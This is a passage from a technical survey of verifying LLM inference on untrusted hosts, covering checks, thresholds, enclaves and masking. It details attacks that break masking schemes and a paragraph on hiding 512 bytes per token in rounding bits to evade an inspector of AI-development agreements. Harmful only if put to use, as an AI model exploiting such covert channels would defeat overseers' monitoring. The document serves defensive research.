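where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, use this bound for products inside attention. Independent vectors multiply the probabilities, as in the original check.

| Longest error row | Bound for one vector | Bound for eight vectors |
|---|---|---|
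| ε/4 | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| ε | 68% | 4.7% |
| 10ε | 8.0% | 1 in 600 million |
| 100ε | 0.8% | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The guarantee is therefore useful only for errors well above the tolerance. As in the field version, the host must not know the random vector when it chooses its result.

### Setting the threshold

Alpay and Başaran set the threshold by measurement. They compute correct products C = AB on a GPU and calculate a residual for each, which is the largest absolute entry of A(BX) − CX divided by the largest absolute entry of CX, where the columns of X are random vectors. For each precision and matrix size, the threshold is three times the largest residual from these runs.

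For FP16, another 16-bit format, this gave a threshold of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. A correct product later had a residual of 3.06 × 10⁻⁴, about 1.5 times the largest value in the calibration runs, so the check would have rejected it without the safety margin. When the researchers flipped one bit in that product, the residual rose to 2.01 × 10⁻³ and the check rejected it. The check also rejected a product computed in 8-bit floating point, which had a residual of 1.58 × 10⁻³, so the method can detect a host that secretly lowers the precision.

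A threshold can instead come from rounding theory. *TAO* (2025) uses the rule that each basic operation has a relative error of at most u (2⁻²⁴ for FP32) to calculate an error bound for every output entry. This bound holds on any hardware that follows the rule, but a worst-case bound can be very loose. Veit multiplied random FP32 matrices with 16,384 rows on two kinds of server GPU and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. The largest error was about 0.005, while the standard worst-case formula allows about 10 for a typical entry, or 2,000 times as much.

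Measured thresholds are tighter, but Veit objects that taking the tolerance from the implementation under test is circular. A malicious host that supplies the calibration runs can add errors to them to raise its own threshold. The verifier should calibrate on a machine it controls, using the same precision as the host and the kernels it expects the host to use.

Engineers who look for hardware faults sometimes set the threshold by how much error the model can tolerate. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that allows perplexity to rise by 0.3. That is about 100 times the increase for Qwen3-32B in Maverick, and it is too loose for a verifier meant to catch deliberate changes.

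False alarms limit how low a threshold can go. A 1,000-token answer from Qwen3-32B involves 257,000 weight products. If an honest product fails one check in a million, and the failures are independent, about 23% of honest answers will trigger at least one false alarm. Integer checks do not produce false alarms.

### Measured cost and detection

Veit timed a Freivalds check with ten random vectors as a percentage of the time for the product itself.

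| Rows in each matrix | Nvidia H100, FP32 | AMD MI300X, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 185% | 330% |
| 4,096 | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| 16,384 | 1.06% | 1.25% |
| 32,768 | 0.48% | 0.59% |

The check takes longer than the product for small matrices, but only a small fraction of the product's time for large ones. In BF16, where GPUs multiply large matrices much faster, it took 2.69% of the product's time on the H100 and 1.55% on the MI300X at the largest size. At 4,096 rows on the H100, checking all ten vectors together took 8% of the product's time, compared with 55% when they were checked one after another. Veit ran the check on the same GPU as the product, which suits a test for hardware faults. A client that distrusts the GPU must run the check elsewhere, usually on a slower processor, so the check will take longer.

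Veit also altered single entries by different amounts, with 40 trials for each amount. The check, now with 20 vectors, caught none of the errors at half the threshold or below. At the threshold, it caught 60% to 82%, depending on the hardware, and at 1.5 times the threshold or above, it caught them all. Larger matrices gave the same pattern.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, timed an audit of a whole BF16 model. The audit lengthened the forward pass by 25.8%, from about 0.47 to 0.59 seconds. Running the model twice and comparing the outputs took 0.88 seconds. The audit flagged all 16 faulty sets of predictions from an earlier series and raised no false alarms in eight healthy runs. However, this was a small chemistry model. The audit also used row and column checksums, which a malicious host can evade, so the results apply only to accidental faults.

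### What a cheat can hide below the threshold

A malicious host can keep every error just small enough to pass. The possible damage depends partly on how the verifier defines the threshold. Alpay and Başaran divide by the largest entry of CX, so the allowed error is the same for large and small rows. If the largest entry is 1,000, their FP16 threshold allows a difference of 0.606. A host could then replace a row with zeros and still pass the check if that row's correct entries in CX were no larger than 0.5. *TAO* avoids this weakness by setting a separate bound for each entry.

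Small errors can also add up across layers. Suppose each of 64 layers adds an error of size ε, and the layers neither amplify nor shrink earlier errors. Honest rounding errors point in roughly random directions, so their total is about √64 = 8 times ε. A cheating server can try to align its errors so that they total 64ε. If each layer also amplified the incoming error by 10%, the total for aligned errors could exceed 4,000ε.

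Rounding differences accumulate in real models. Jin and colleagues found that the gap between recorded and recomputed values grew as they recomputed more layers in one block. Cankaya compared two versions of Nvidia's software on the same type of GPU and found differences of 1 to 5% in a model's hidden states. A verifier that compared only the final hidden states would need a tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences. Checking each product separately allows a much tighter threshold, but each check starts from values that already contain the host's earlier errors, so the checks do not limit the total error.

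An accumulated error matters most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If the scores are 14.02 and 14.00, and the host can shift each by 0.015, it can lower the first to 14.005 and raise the second to 14.015, so that the second token is chosen instead. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

The verifier can rule this out when the gap between the two highest scores is more than twice the largest possible error in either. Otherwise, it can recompute more carefully. Yi and colleagues used a similar rule for deciding which drug compounds to test. Recomputing only the predictions that the audit had flagged left one wrong decision, about the compound closest to the cutoff. When they also recomputed the 68 of 2,009 compounds nearest a boundary, every decision matched the healthy run. For a language model, a reliable bound on the error in the final scores is hard to obtain because it has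 to include the errors from every earlier layer.

Chen and colleagues defend the tolerance because language models often work well despite small losses of precision. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary rounding, but a malicious host could try to choose errors that produce a particular token. Veit altered single entries, and the faults that Yi and colleagues studied came from defective GPUs. Neither experiment shows how much harm a host could do by searching for the most damaging error below the threshold.

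Differences in rounding can also carry hidden messages. Cankaya's June 2026 paper considers a data centre whose owner might secretly break an agreement on AI development. An inspector who accepts approximate matches leaves the owner some choice over the exact output. If the owner can choose the last bit of each number in a vector of 4,096 numbers, they can send 512 bytes per token to an accomplice who receives the vectors, even if the inspector monitors all the traffic. The owner could also run unreported requests or modified software and blame the differences on rounding.

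A designer who controls the host's software and expects a malicious host should therefore prefer integer arithmetic. A tolerance is better for detecting hardware faults and crude substitutions, or when the host cannot change its model's arithmetic.

### Deterministic kernels and their cost

A verifier that re-runs part of the work needs no tolerance for rounding if its results match the host's bit for bit. Batch-invariant kernels help by adding terms in the same order however many requests the server is processing. This removes the largest source of moment-to-moment variation, and a cheating host can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

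Estimates of how much these kernels slow inference vary. Veit reports that kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made matrix products about 20% slower and complete inference 1.6 to 2.1 times slower than the usual software. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels of its V4 model and negligible overhead for batch-invariant decoding. The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on how well engineers optimise the kernels. Veit also cites a slowdown of up to 37.9% for deterministic attention, but only for a step used in training and not in inference.

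Cankaya shows that exact matching is possible even with ordinary kernels, as long as they do not add partial results in the order they arrive. The host has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divides the model among GPUs, and the batch size at each pass. Only the batch size normally changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one integer per pass.

The verifier does not need the same GPU as the server. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

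The rounding in ordinary kernels often changes with the batch size, so an unreported request can leave a trace in the results that helps an inspector find hidden workloads. Batch-invariant kernels remove this trace because their rounding doesn't depend on the batch size.

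## Checking what the protected part of a model receives

Suppose an enclave holds the last ten layers of an 80-layer model, and the host runs the first 70. For every token, the host gives the enclave a hidden state. If the enclave accepts any vector, the host can extract the protected weights, as in the identity-matrix example, or steer the answer. The enclave can't determine from the vector alone which prompt or which layers produced it.

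Signatures alone don't show that a hidden state was computed correctly. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network of independent machines that each run a segment of a model. Every hidden state passed between segments is signed, so nobody can alter, drop or reorder it on the way without detection. But a machine can still sign a wrong hidden state, and the network needs separate audits to catch that.

The enclave can instead rebuild the hidden state from matrix products that the host computes and the enclave checks.

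### The procedure

1. **Fix the prompt and the weights.** The client sends the prompt to the enclave over the attested connection, and the enclave passes the tokens to the host. The enclave has already prepared a secret check for each weight matrix in the host's layers, using weights whose hash matches the published one. It looks up the prompt tokens' initial vectors in a table that it has verified in the same way.
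2. **Receive a claimed product.** The host sends a vector y and claims that y = Wx for the next weight matrix W.
3. **Check the product.** For x, the enclave uses the vector it computed itself, not one from the host.
4. **Do the cheap step locally.** The enclave computes the normalisation, attention or activation that follows the product.
5. **Use the result as the next input.** The enclave returns to step 2 until it has gone through all 70 layers.
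6. **Reject on any failure.** The enclave stops, sends the host nothing from the protected layers and discards its secret checks.

The vector that the enclave holds after layer 70 is the input to the protected layers, so the enclave never needs the host's version of that hidden state. The host has the prompt, so it can run its layers in one go without waiting for the enclave between matrix products.

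A layer of Llama 70B has seven weight matrices, four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the steps after it. The earlier count lists only four products per layer for Qwen3-32B because its software merges some of these matrices. For each token, the seven products take about 856 million multiplications. Checking them with one secret vector takes about 162,000, or 5,300 times fewer.

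LambdaClass measured about 1.3 milliseconds per token to check ten layers of this model on a CPU, compared with the 10 milliseconds for a full check. The checking time is therefore roughly proportional to the number of layers, so 70 layers would take about 9 milliseconds per token.

### Why checking each product covers the whole chain

The proof is by induction. The input to the first product is correct because the enclave computed it from the client's tokens. If a product's input is correct and the product passes its check, its output is also correct, except with probability at most the soundness error. The enclave does the next non-linear step itself, so the input to the following product is correct too.

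If the hidden state after layer 70 is wrong, there must therefore be a first wrong product in the chain, which had the right input and still passed its check. Tramèr and Boneh use this argument to prove that n layers, each checked with k random vectors from a set S, have a total soundness error of at most about n/|S|ᵏ. The bound holds even if the enclave uses the same secret vectors for every layer.

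Transformers also add earlier hidden states to later results. Tramèr and Boneh handle similar side branches in image networks by checking the products in both branches and combining the results in the enclave. In a transformer, the enclave keeps the earlier hidden state and does the addition itself. If the enclave accepted the sum from the host, the host could add any vector to it.

The procedure limits the host to hidden states that real text produces, but a host that can pose as a client can still choose that text. The enclave should also return only the chosen token, since full output vectors can reveal the weights even when every input comes from real text.

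### What breaks if a link is missing

A correct product of the wrong input passes the check if the host supplies both the input and the result. In the earlier example modulo 101, W = [2 −1; 3 4], s = (37, 58) and v = (46, 94). The right input is (1, 2), but the host uses (1, 0) and returns (2, 3), the correct product for that input. If the enclave takes (1, 0) from the host, the result passes because v·(1, 0) and s·(2, 3) both equal 46. When the enclave uses its own input, (1, 2), it rejects the result because v·(1, 2) is 32.

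**Stale keys and values** are a risk because attention for a new token uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. If the enclave stores these in the host's memory to save space, the host could return keys from another conversation, and every weight product for the new token would still be correct. Encryption with an integrity check is not enough, because an old entry would still pass the check. The enclave has to bind each entry to its conversation, layer and position, or keep the entries in its own memory. The client in Merbaum and colleagues' system computes attention itself from products it has checked, so it does not depend on keys stored by the server. CommitLLM, the LambdaClass protocol, checks only a sample of the stored entries in its routine audits and could miss a few altered ones, but a deeper audit opens all the entries.

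**Wrong token positions** change the meaning of a text without changing any weight product. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Suppose the rotation is 30 degrees per position, and a query at position 5 and a key at position 3 both start as (1, 0). Their score is cos 60° = 0.5. If the host labels the key as position 5, the score becomes 1 and the key's token gets more attention than it should. The enclave therefore has to count the tokens and apply the rotations itself. It also has to apply the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones.

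If the enclave prepares its checks from the wrong weights, those weights will pass every check. When the checks are prepared from the right weights, the host cannot skip a layer or use layer 13's matrix for layer 12, because each matrix has its own v. But the weights alone do not define the computation. A host that could change a scaling factor, for example, could alter a result without changing the weights. ProvableWorldModel, an open-source project that verifies a small transformer for planning a robot's actions, also fixes the scaling factors, rounding rules, lookup tables and order of operations.

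**The wrong next token** would make the next pass start from the wrong input. In the example, the protected layers come last, so the enclave chooses each token and knows what the next pass should start from. If the protected layers were in the middle, the host would run the final layers and could report a token the model didn't produce. The enclave would then have to check those layers too, including the final matrix that scores the tokens.

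The enclave also has to finish its checks before it replies. The hardware module built by Xue and colleagues includes a release guard that holds back every output until its checks have passed. The module also labels its one-time random numbers by session and purpose, so the host cannot replay them elsewhere.

### Why attention is the hard case

The computation for attention grows with the length of the text, so recomputing it in the enclave is practical only when the text is short. ProvableWorldModel's transformer looks at three time steps, and its verifier recomputes attention exactly in integer arithmetic. Verification took 38 milliseconds, compared with 130 milliseconds for running the model.

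CommitLLM also recomputes attention, but compares the result only approximately because the provider's GPU works in floating point. LambdaClass tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. After conversion to 8-bit integers, over 99.8% of the values differed by at most one step, but the largest differences were 8 or 9 steps. Nine steps are 7% of the largest value, 127, so a verifier that allows this difference everywhere gives a malicious host considerable freedom.

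With long texts, even moving the data becomes a problem. For a 6,000-token prompt, each layer of LLaMA3-8B, with its 32 attention heads, produces 32 × 6,000² ≈ 1.15 billion attention scores, or 2.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The layer's hidden states take only 49 megabytes. If the GPU computes the scores and the enclave computes softmax, the GPU has to send the scores to the enclave and receive the resulting weights in each of the 32 layers.

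In decoding, the main burden is the KV cache, which holds the stored keys and values. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example without an enclave. A user asks a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document, and the server keeps the document's cache for Llama-3.1-405B in ordinary memory. Moving the 33-gigabyte cache to the GPU takes about 500 milliseconds, while processing the question on the GPU takes 12.8 milliseconds.

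An enclave slows such transfers. An ordinary GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory, so the enclave first copies the data to shared memory, and the GPU fetches it from there. On the machine that Chen and colleagues used, the first step ran at up to 32 gigabytes per second and the second at about 15, although the connection can nominally reach 64. At 15 gigabytes per second, the 33 gigabytes would take 2.2 seconds.

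A GPU with its own protections has a similar bottleneck. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that data moving between a confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia GPU also pass through shared buffers, in encrypted or authenticated form. Each transfer adds a fixed overhead, and the GPU has a limited number of secure copy channels. Computation that stays inside the GPU runs almost as fast as it would without protection. A designer should therefore move as little data as possible, in a few large transfers.

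### How VeriAttn checks attention on the GPU

VeriAttn (Chen et al., June 2026) has the GPU compute almost all of attention and return only what the enclave needs for its checks. The enclave is a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX. Its hardware and attested code are trusted, but the GPU and its software may return arbitrary values.

For each attention head in prefill, the steps are as follows.

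1. The enclave sends the GPU the queries Q, keys K and values V.
2. The GPU computes the scores S = QKᵀ/√d, applies the mask and takes the exponential of every score to get a matrix E. It also computes U = EV.
3. The GPU returns E and U. The scores stay on the GPU.
4. The enclave checks E against its own Q and K, and adds up each row of E.
5. It checks U against E and its own V, then divides each row of U by the corresponding row sum. This completes softmax and gives the attention output.

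The enclave checks U with the Gaussian variant of Freivalds' algorithm, which tolerates rounding. That method cannot check exponentials, because they are not linear. For those, Chen and colleagues use the fact that a logarithm turns a product of exponentials into a sum of scores. The enclave draws secret whole numbers aᵢ from 1 to N and tests, for each row, whether

log(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · …) ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …,

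where yᵢ is the exponential that the GPU returned and sᵢ is the true score. The enclave does not need the individual scores for the right-hand side. It adds up the keys with the weights aᵢ and multiplies the total by the query once. This takes one logarithm per row instead of an exponential for every entry.

Suppose the scores are 1 and 2 and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. The right-hand side is 3 + 10 = 13. With the correct exponentials, 2.718 and 7.389, the left-hand side is also 13. If the GPU returns 8 instead of 7.389, the left-hand side becomes 3 + 5 × 2.079 = 13.40. The enclave multiplies the difference between the two sides by a random number from a normal distribution and rejects the row if the result exceeds a tolerance.

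A single wrong exponential always changes the left-hand side, because every aᵢ is at least 1. If the host multiplies one exponential by c and divides another by c, the left-hand side changes by (a₁ − a₂) log c. This change is zero if a₁ = a₂, which happens with probability 1/N.

Chen and colleagues count only exact cancellation in their bound and treat any difference within the tolerance as rounding. But a host can also benefit from near-cancellation. For example, if log c is 0.02 and the enclave accepts differences up to 0.05, the errors pass whenever a₁ and a₂ are at most 2 apart, which is about five times as likely as exact cancellation. A designer should therefore choose a much larger N than the bound alone requires.

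Prefill still has to move E, which is as large as the score matrix, but only once and in one direction. The GPU sends E in pieces, so the enclave can check one piece while the GPU computes the next. The enclave can check U only after it has accepted all of E for that group of heads.

During decoding, the enclave keeps the complete KV cache, and the GPU holds a copy of as much of it as fits. A GPU that uses a stale key or value fails the check, because the enclave tests the result against its own copy. The check on U needs the product of V with a secret random vector. The enclave stores this product and appends one number for each new token instead of recomputing it from all the values.

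If the cache does not fit on the GPU, the enclave and the GPU share the work. Attention is a weighted average, so each can add up its own exponentials and its own values multiplied by them. Suppose the GPU has exponentials 1 and 3 for the values 10 and 20, and the enclave has exponential 4 for the value 5. The GPU's weighted values add up to 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 and its exponentials to 4. The enclave's sums are 4 × 5 = 20 and 4. The result is (70 + 20)/(4 + 4) = 11.25, the same as if one processor had done everything. In a test that started with no cached entries on the GPU, the best split usually sent the GPU 40% to 60% of the entries, which was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending it all of them.

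### VeriAttn's measured gains and limits

Chen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on an Nvidia H20 GPU, one request at a time. The "simple split" in the table computes softmax in the enclave and the matrix products on the GPU.

| Measurement | Speedup over simple split | Speedup over enclave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 times | 3.14 to 5.19 times |
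| Time per output token, 10,000-token output | 3.86 to 5.42 times | 2.21 to 3.15 times |

In decoding, the simple split was slower than using no GPU because it spent so much time moving data. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system, took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn in both phases.

The checks themselves were much faster than recomputing attention in the enclave. For Qwen3-14B and a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds instead of 2.34, and checking U took 0.036 seconds instead of 0.41. During decoding with 10,000 stored tokens, the two checks together took 0.72 milliseconds instead of 11.07.

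The decoding speedups depend on the researchers' decision to let the GPU cache only 2,000 tokens, although it had 96 gigabytes of memory. LLaMA3-8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so the whole 10,500-token conversation would have taken 1.4 gigabytes. The limit reasonably imitates a GPU full of other users' requests, but a lightly loaded server would probably gain less. The comparison also leaves out an unprotected GPU, so the speedups do not show how much verification slows decoding overall.

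The checks caught all 1,000 sets of altered results in each of four tests and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs of each. However, the alterations were random and fairly large. Each changed an entry by at least 0.01, so an exponential of 0.001 would have become either negative or at least 11 times as large. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a host that looks for the most damaging error below the tolerance.

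The clean runs are also too few to predict how often a correct long answer would fail the check. There were no false alarms in 1,000 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a 1,000-token answer from a 40-layer model involves 40,000 attention steps. With VeriAttn, though, each of the four models generated the same 100 tokens from a 6,000-token prompt as it did with ordinary attention.

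VeriAttn hides nothing from the GPU, which sees the prompt and the weights. Chen and colleagues also exclude side channels and refusals to answer. Side channels threaten integrity as well as privacy, because a host that learned the secret numbers aᵢ could choose errors that cancel. Hiding the prompt would be difficult in this design because the GPU performs several linear and non-linear steps in a row, and a simple mask stops working once the exponential is applied.

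### The error budget for a whole answer

A designer has to choose the soundness error of each check so that the error for the whole answer is acceptable. Suppose the host runs all 80 layers of a model with seven weight matrices each, and the model generates 1,000 tokens. The enclave then checks

80 × 7 × 1,000 = 560,000 products.

The simplest bound adds up the soundness errors of all the checks.

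| Field | Secret vectors per product | Bound for 560,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| 31-bit | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,800) |
| 31-bit | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 61-bit | 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The prompt adds only 560 checks if the enclave checks all its tokens together, and the final scoring matrix adds one check per generated token. For a million answers of this length, the checks' error probabilities add up to more than 1 with one vector in a 31-bit field, so the sum gives no guarantee. With two vectors, the sum is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The second vector is usually worth using because it adds only about 162,000 multiplications per layer and token. Xue and colleagues use three vectors in a 61-bit field, which leaves a much larger margin, with a total error probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ for up to 4.3 billion batches of checks.

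These figures apply only to exact checks. If the check on attention has a tolerance, the induction shows only that each hidden state is close to the correct one. The designer then needs a separate limit on how far the errors can grow.

Stopping at the first failure makes the bound for exact checks much smaller, because the host can get a wrong answer accepted only if its first wrong product passes, as with any secret check prepared in advance. The chance of that is at most 1/p, or about 1 in 2 billion for one vector in a 31-bit field, whether the answer involves 560 products or 560,000.

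If the enclave instead asks the host to resend a rejected product, each resend gives the host another attempt, and 560,000 attempts bring the bound back to 1 in 3,800. Automatically retrying the whole answer has the same effect, even with new secret vectors, although each retry counts as only one attempt. Hardware faults can also cause rejections, so a service may want to allow a few retries. It should limit their number, draw new secret vectors each time and move the request to another host if the failures continue.

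## Hiding the inputs from the host while checking its work

Checking the host's results does not keep the prompt secret. In VeriAttn and in Maverick's verification-only mode, the host sees every token. Sending hidden states instead of text would not help much. *SpliTEE* describes an attacker who trains a language model to recover text from the vectors an enclave sends to its GPU. When the vectors were unprotected, this attack reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy.

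### Adding and removing a mask

The trusted side can hide each vector by adding random numbers to it. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the trusted side can later subtract the effect of those numbers from the result.

1. Before the request, draw a mask r, a vector of uniformly random field elements, and compute u = Wr.
2. Send the host x + r instead of x.
3. Receive W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
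4. Check this result against x + r, then subtract u to get Wx.

The earlier example, modulo 101, has W = [2 −1; 3 4] and x = (1, 2). If r = (60, 75), then u = Wr = (45, 480) ≡ (45, 76). The host receives x + r = (61, 77) and returns (45, 491) ≡ (45, 87). Subtracting u gives (0, 11), the correct product. The secret check works on the masked values. With s = (37, 58) and v = (46, 94), both s·(45, 87) and v·(61, 77) equal 45 modulo 101.

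The host learns nothing about x from the message (61, 77) because every possible input is equally likely to produce it, as with the single number masked earlier. In practice, the trusted side generates its masks from a short secret seed, as Tramèr and Boneh do in Slalom, so the secrecy depends on the random number generator.

Each mask is safe to use only once. Suppose the enclave uses (60, 75) again for the input (4, 2) and sends (64, 77). Subtracting the two messages gives (3, 0), so the host learns that the two inputs differ by 3 in the first entry and are equal in the second. If the host knows one of the inputs, perhaps because it submitted that prompt, it can work out the other. A host can also try to force reuse by restarting the enclave from an old saved state. The enclave therefore needs a new seed at every start or a counter that the host cannot rewind.

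### What masks cost

Computing u = Wr takes as much work as computing Wx. Since each mask can be used only once, masking lets the trusted side do its multiplications earlier but doesn't reduce their number. For Qwen3-32B, the masks for one token require 257 matrix-vector products, a full pass through the weights. The resulting vectors take up about 19 megabytes at four bytes per number, so preparing for 1,000 tokens requires about 19 gigabytes of storage.

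Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), point out that Slalom's preparation and online work together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. The GPU is idle during the preparation, and a busy service can run out of masks. They also found that Slalom's prototype computes the vectors u outside the enclave, a practice labelled insecure in a code comment.

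Slalom's 4- to 11-fold speedups with privacy therefore cover only the online phase. They apply to a service that has quiet periods to prepare for bursts of requests. The table compares Slalom's throughput with that of an enclave running the whole network.

| Network | Checks only | Masks only | Masks and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 13.0 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, simplified version | 6.4 times | 5.0 times | 4.1 times |
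| ResNet, several sizes | 6.6 to 14.4 times | not given | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

Part of the slowdown comes from the GPU having to compute modulo p on masked values. The GPU also cannot apply an activation function to a masked vector, so it has to return every product to the enclave before the next layer can start. For VGG16, this transfers more than 50 megabytes per image.

Over a network, waiting for round trips takes longer than transferring the data. Merbaum and colleagues reduced the exchanges per token for Qwen3-32B from 449 to 257 by merging matrices that share an input. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, 257 exchanges still add about 2.6 seconds per token. Masking therefore suits an enclave next to its GPU much better than a laptop connected to a distant server.

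### Masks from a small set of stored vectors

Bruhns and colleagues designed Carnival to try to reduce the computation needed for the preparation. The untrusted processor publishes a set of random vectors and the product of W with each one. For every input, the enclave secretly picks some of these vectors and adds them up to make a mask. It adds up the matching products to get u, so it never multiplies by W. Their security proof relies on the difficulty of finding which vectors went into a sum. They reported a speedup of 2.2 to 11 times.

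Merbaum and colleagues showed in 2026 that a version of this scheme leaks information about the input. It saves work only if there are fewer public vectors than entries in the input, and then some linear combinations of entries are zero for every possible mask. Masking doesn't change the value of these combinations, so the host can compute them from the masked input. For example, suppose the public vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). In both, the third entry minus twice the first minus three times the second is zero, so the same is true of any mask made from them. For the input (5, 7, 1), this combination equals −30. If the enclave adds both vectors and sends (6, 8, 6), the host also gets −30.

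The number of such equations the host learns is the number of entries in the hidden state minus the number of public vectors. With 4,096 entries and 256 public vectors, the host would learn 3,840 equations about 4,096 unknowns. It can learn them just by watching, without knowing which vectors the enclave picked. Merbaum and colleagues proved the leak algebraically but did not measure how much of a prompt it would reveal.

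*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on the same shortcut in systems that hide a company's weights from the device's owner. One of these systems, TransLinkGuard, gives the GPU the weights in a secretly shuffled order. Before one of the products in each layer, the enclave masks the input and shuffles it to match the weights.

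Using a fresh mask each time was 37 to 55 times slower than combining a small set of stored noise vectors. For LLaMA-3 8B and a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with stored noise.

To break the version with stored noise, the attacker must deviate by sending chosen vectors. With ten noise vectors, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker sends the enclave about a dozen vectors of zeros. Each reply is pure shuffled noise, and together the replies reveal the ten-dimensional space that contains all the noise.
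2. The attacker builds a filter that removes everything in that space.
3. The attacker sends vectors with a single 1, one for each position. After filtering, each reply shows where the shuffle moved that entry.

In a simulation of the protocol, the attack recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes. Saini and colleagues report that it also scales to models with 405 billion parameters. Storing more noise would not help much, because a 128-megabyte enclave can hold at most 56 noise vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, whose masked vectors have 14,336 entries. An enclave that computed its own inputs from checked products would not accept the zeros, but its masks would still leak linear information about real inputs, as in Carnival.

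Soter and TSQP use stored vectors to check the GPU's work. The enclave mixes test vectors, whose correct results it knows, with the genuine ones. Each test vector is a random combination of ten stored vectors. An attacker first collects two separate sets of requests. The genuine vectors differ between the sets, but the test vectors in both come from the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker finds this space by computing the overlap between the spaces spanned by the two sets. It then processes the test vectors correctly and alters the results for the rest.

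This bypassed the integrity checks completely, although the simulation used normally distributed random numbers instead of real hidden states. A Freivalds check avoids the problem because it covers every result, so the host has no separate test vectors to find.

### How ArrowCloak's hidden weights leaked

ArrowCloak disguises a fine-tuned model's weights before the GPU receives them. It rescales each column of a weight matrix, adds a multiple of a secret vector to it, and shuffles the columns. Every column uses the same secret vector, so the enclave can correct the GPU's results with little computation.

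In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented ArrowRevelio, a passive attack. The attacker copies the disguised weights from the GPU and sends no queries, but needs the public model that the owner started from. Every column of the disguised weights contains a multiple of the same secret vector, so that vector's direction stands out in a singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a matrix. The attacker removes that direction and matches each remaining column to the most similar one in the public model. The matching works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Finally, the attacker estimates the scaling.

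Across six combinations of model and task, the attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.59 percentage points.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The designers showed only that ArrowCloak's equation can be written in a form similar to the learning with errors equation.

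Adding more secret vectors weakens the attack. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 secret vectors to 48.05% with 512, about the rate expected from guessing. But the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. With 512 vectors, correcting one result for a 768 × 768 matrix also takes about 786,000 multiplications, more than the 590,000 needed to compute the product directly.

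### Masks from sparse secrets and a code

Merbaum and colleagues also build masks from public vectors, but they draw from a set with many more vectors than the input has entries. For an input with 8,192 entries, there are 65,536 public vectors, which are the columns of a matrix G that defines an error-correcting code. The client picks 156 of them at random, multiplies each by a random nonzero number, and adds the results to get the mask r. So r = Ge, where e is a secret vector with 156 nonzero entries.

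The preparation computes P = WG once. Since Wr = Pe, the client can remove the mask's effect by combining 156 columns of P. Making and removing a mask takes about 1.4 million multiplications, compared with 67.1 million for computing Wr directly.

For example, take the same W and let the public vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The columns of P are (2, 3), (−1, 4), (1, 7) and (0, 11). If the client adds 5 times the third vector and 9 times the fourth, the mask r is (14, 23). The same combination of P's columns is (5, 134) ≡ (5, 33), which equals Wr.

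The public vectors span the whole space, so no linear formula cancels every mask, as one does in Carnival. The masks are not truly random, though, because each combines only 156 public vectors. Privacy rests on the dual-LPN (learning parity with noise) assumption that nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish Ge from a uniformly random vector, even if they know G. Nobody has proved this for the code in Maverick. Merbaum and colleagues chose 156 to resist linear tests, which look for a combination of the mask's entries that is not quite random. They say all known practical attacks on suitable codes are linear tests.

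Reed–Solomon codes would be insecure for masks because a fast decoding algorithm can recover e. They are fine for checking results, and Merbaum and colleagues used one in their test of replacing challenges.

This design therefore gives a weaker guarantee of privacy than of integrity. Even a host with unlimited computing power cannot reliably get a wrong result accepted, but it could recover the masks. A host that stores today's traffic could read the prompts later if someone breaks the cryptographic assumption behind the masks.

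Storage is the other main drawback. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, P takes 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number, 32 times as much as the weights at one byte each.

### Maverick compared with MOSAIC

MOSAIC targets the same setting as Maverick's privacy mode, in which a trusted GPU passes work to untrusted GPUs in the same data centre. Unlike Maverick, it adds noise to the outputs. Merbaum and colleagues ran both systems on Qwen2.5-72B with prompts of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, using Nvidia H200 GPUs in one machine.

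| | Maverick | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
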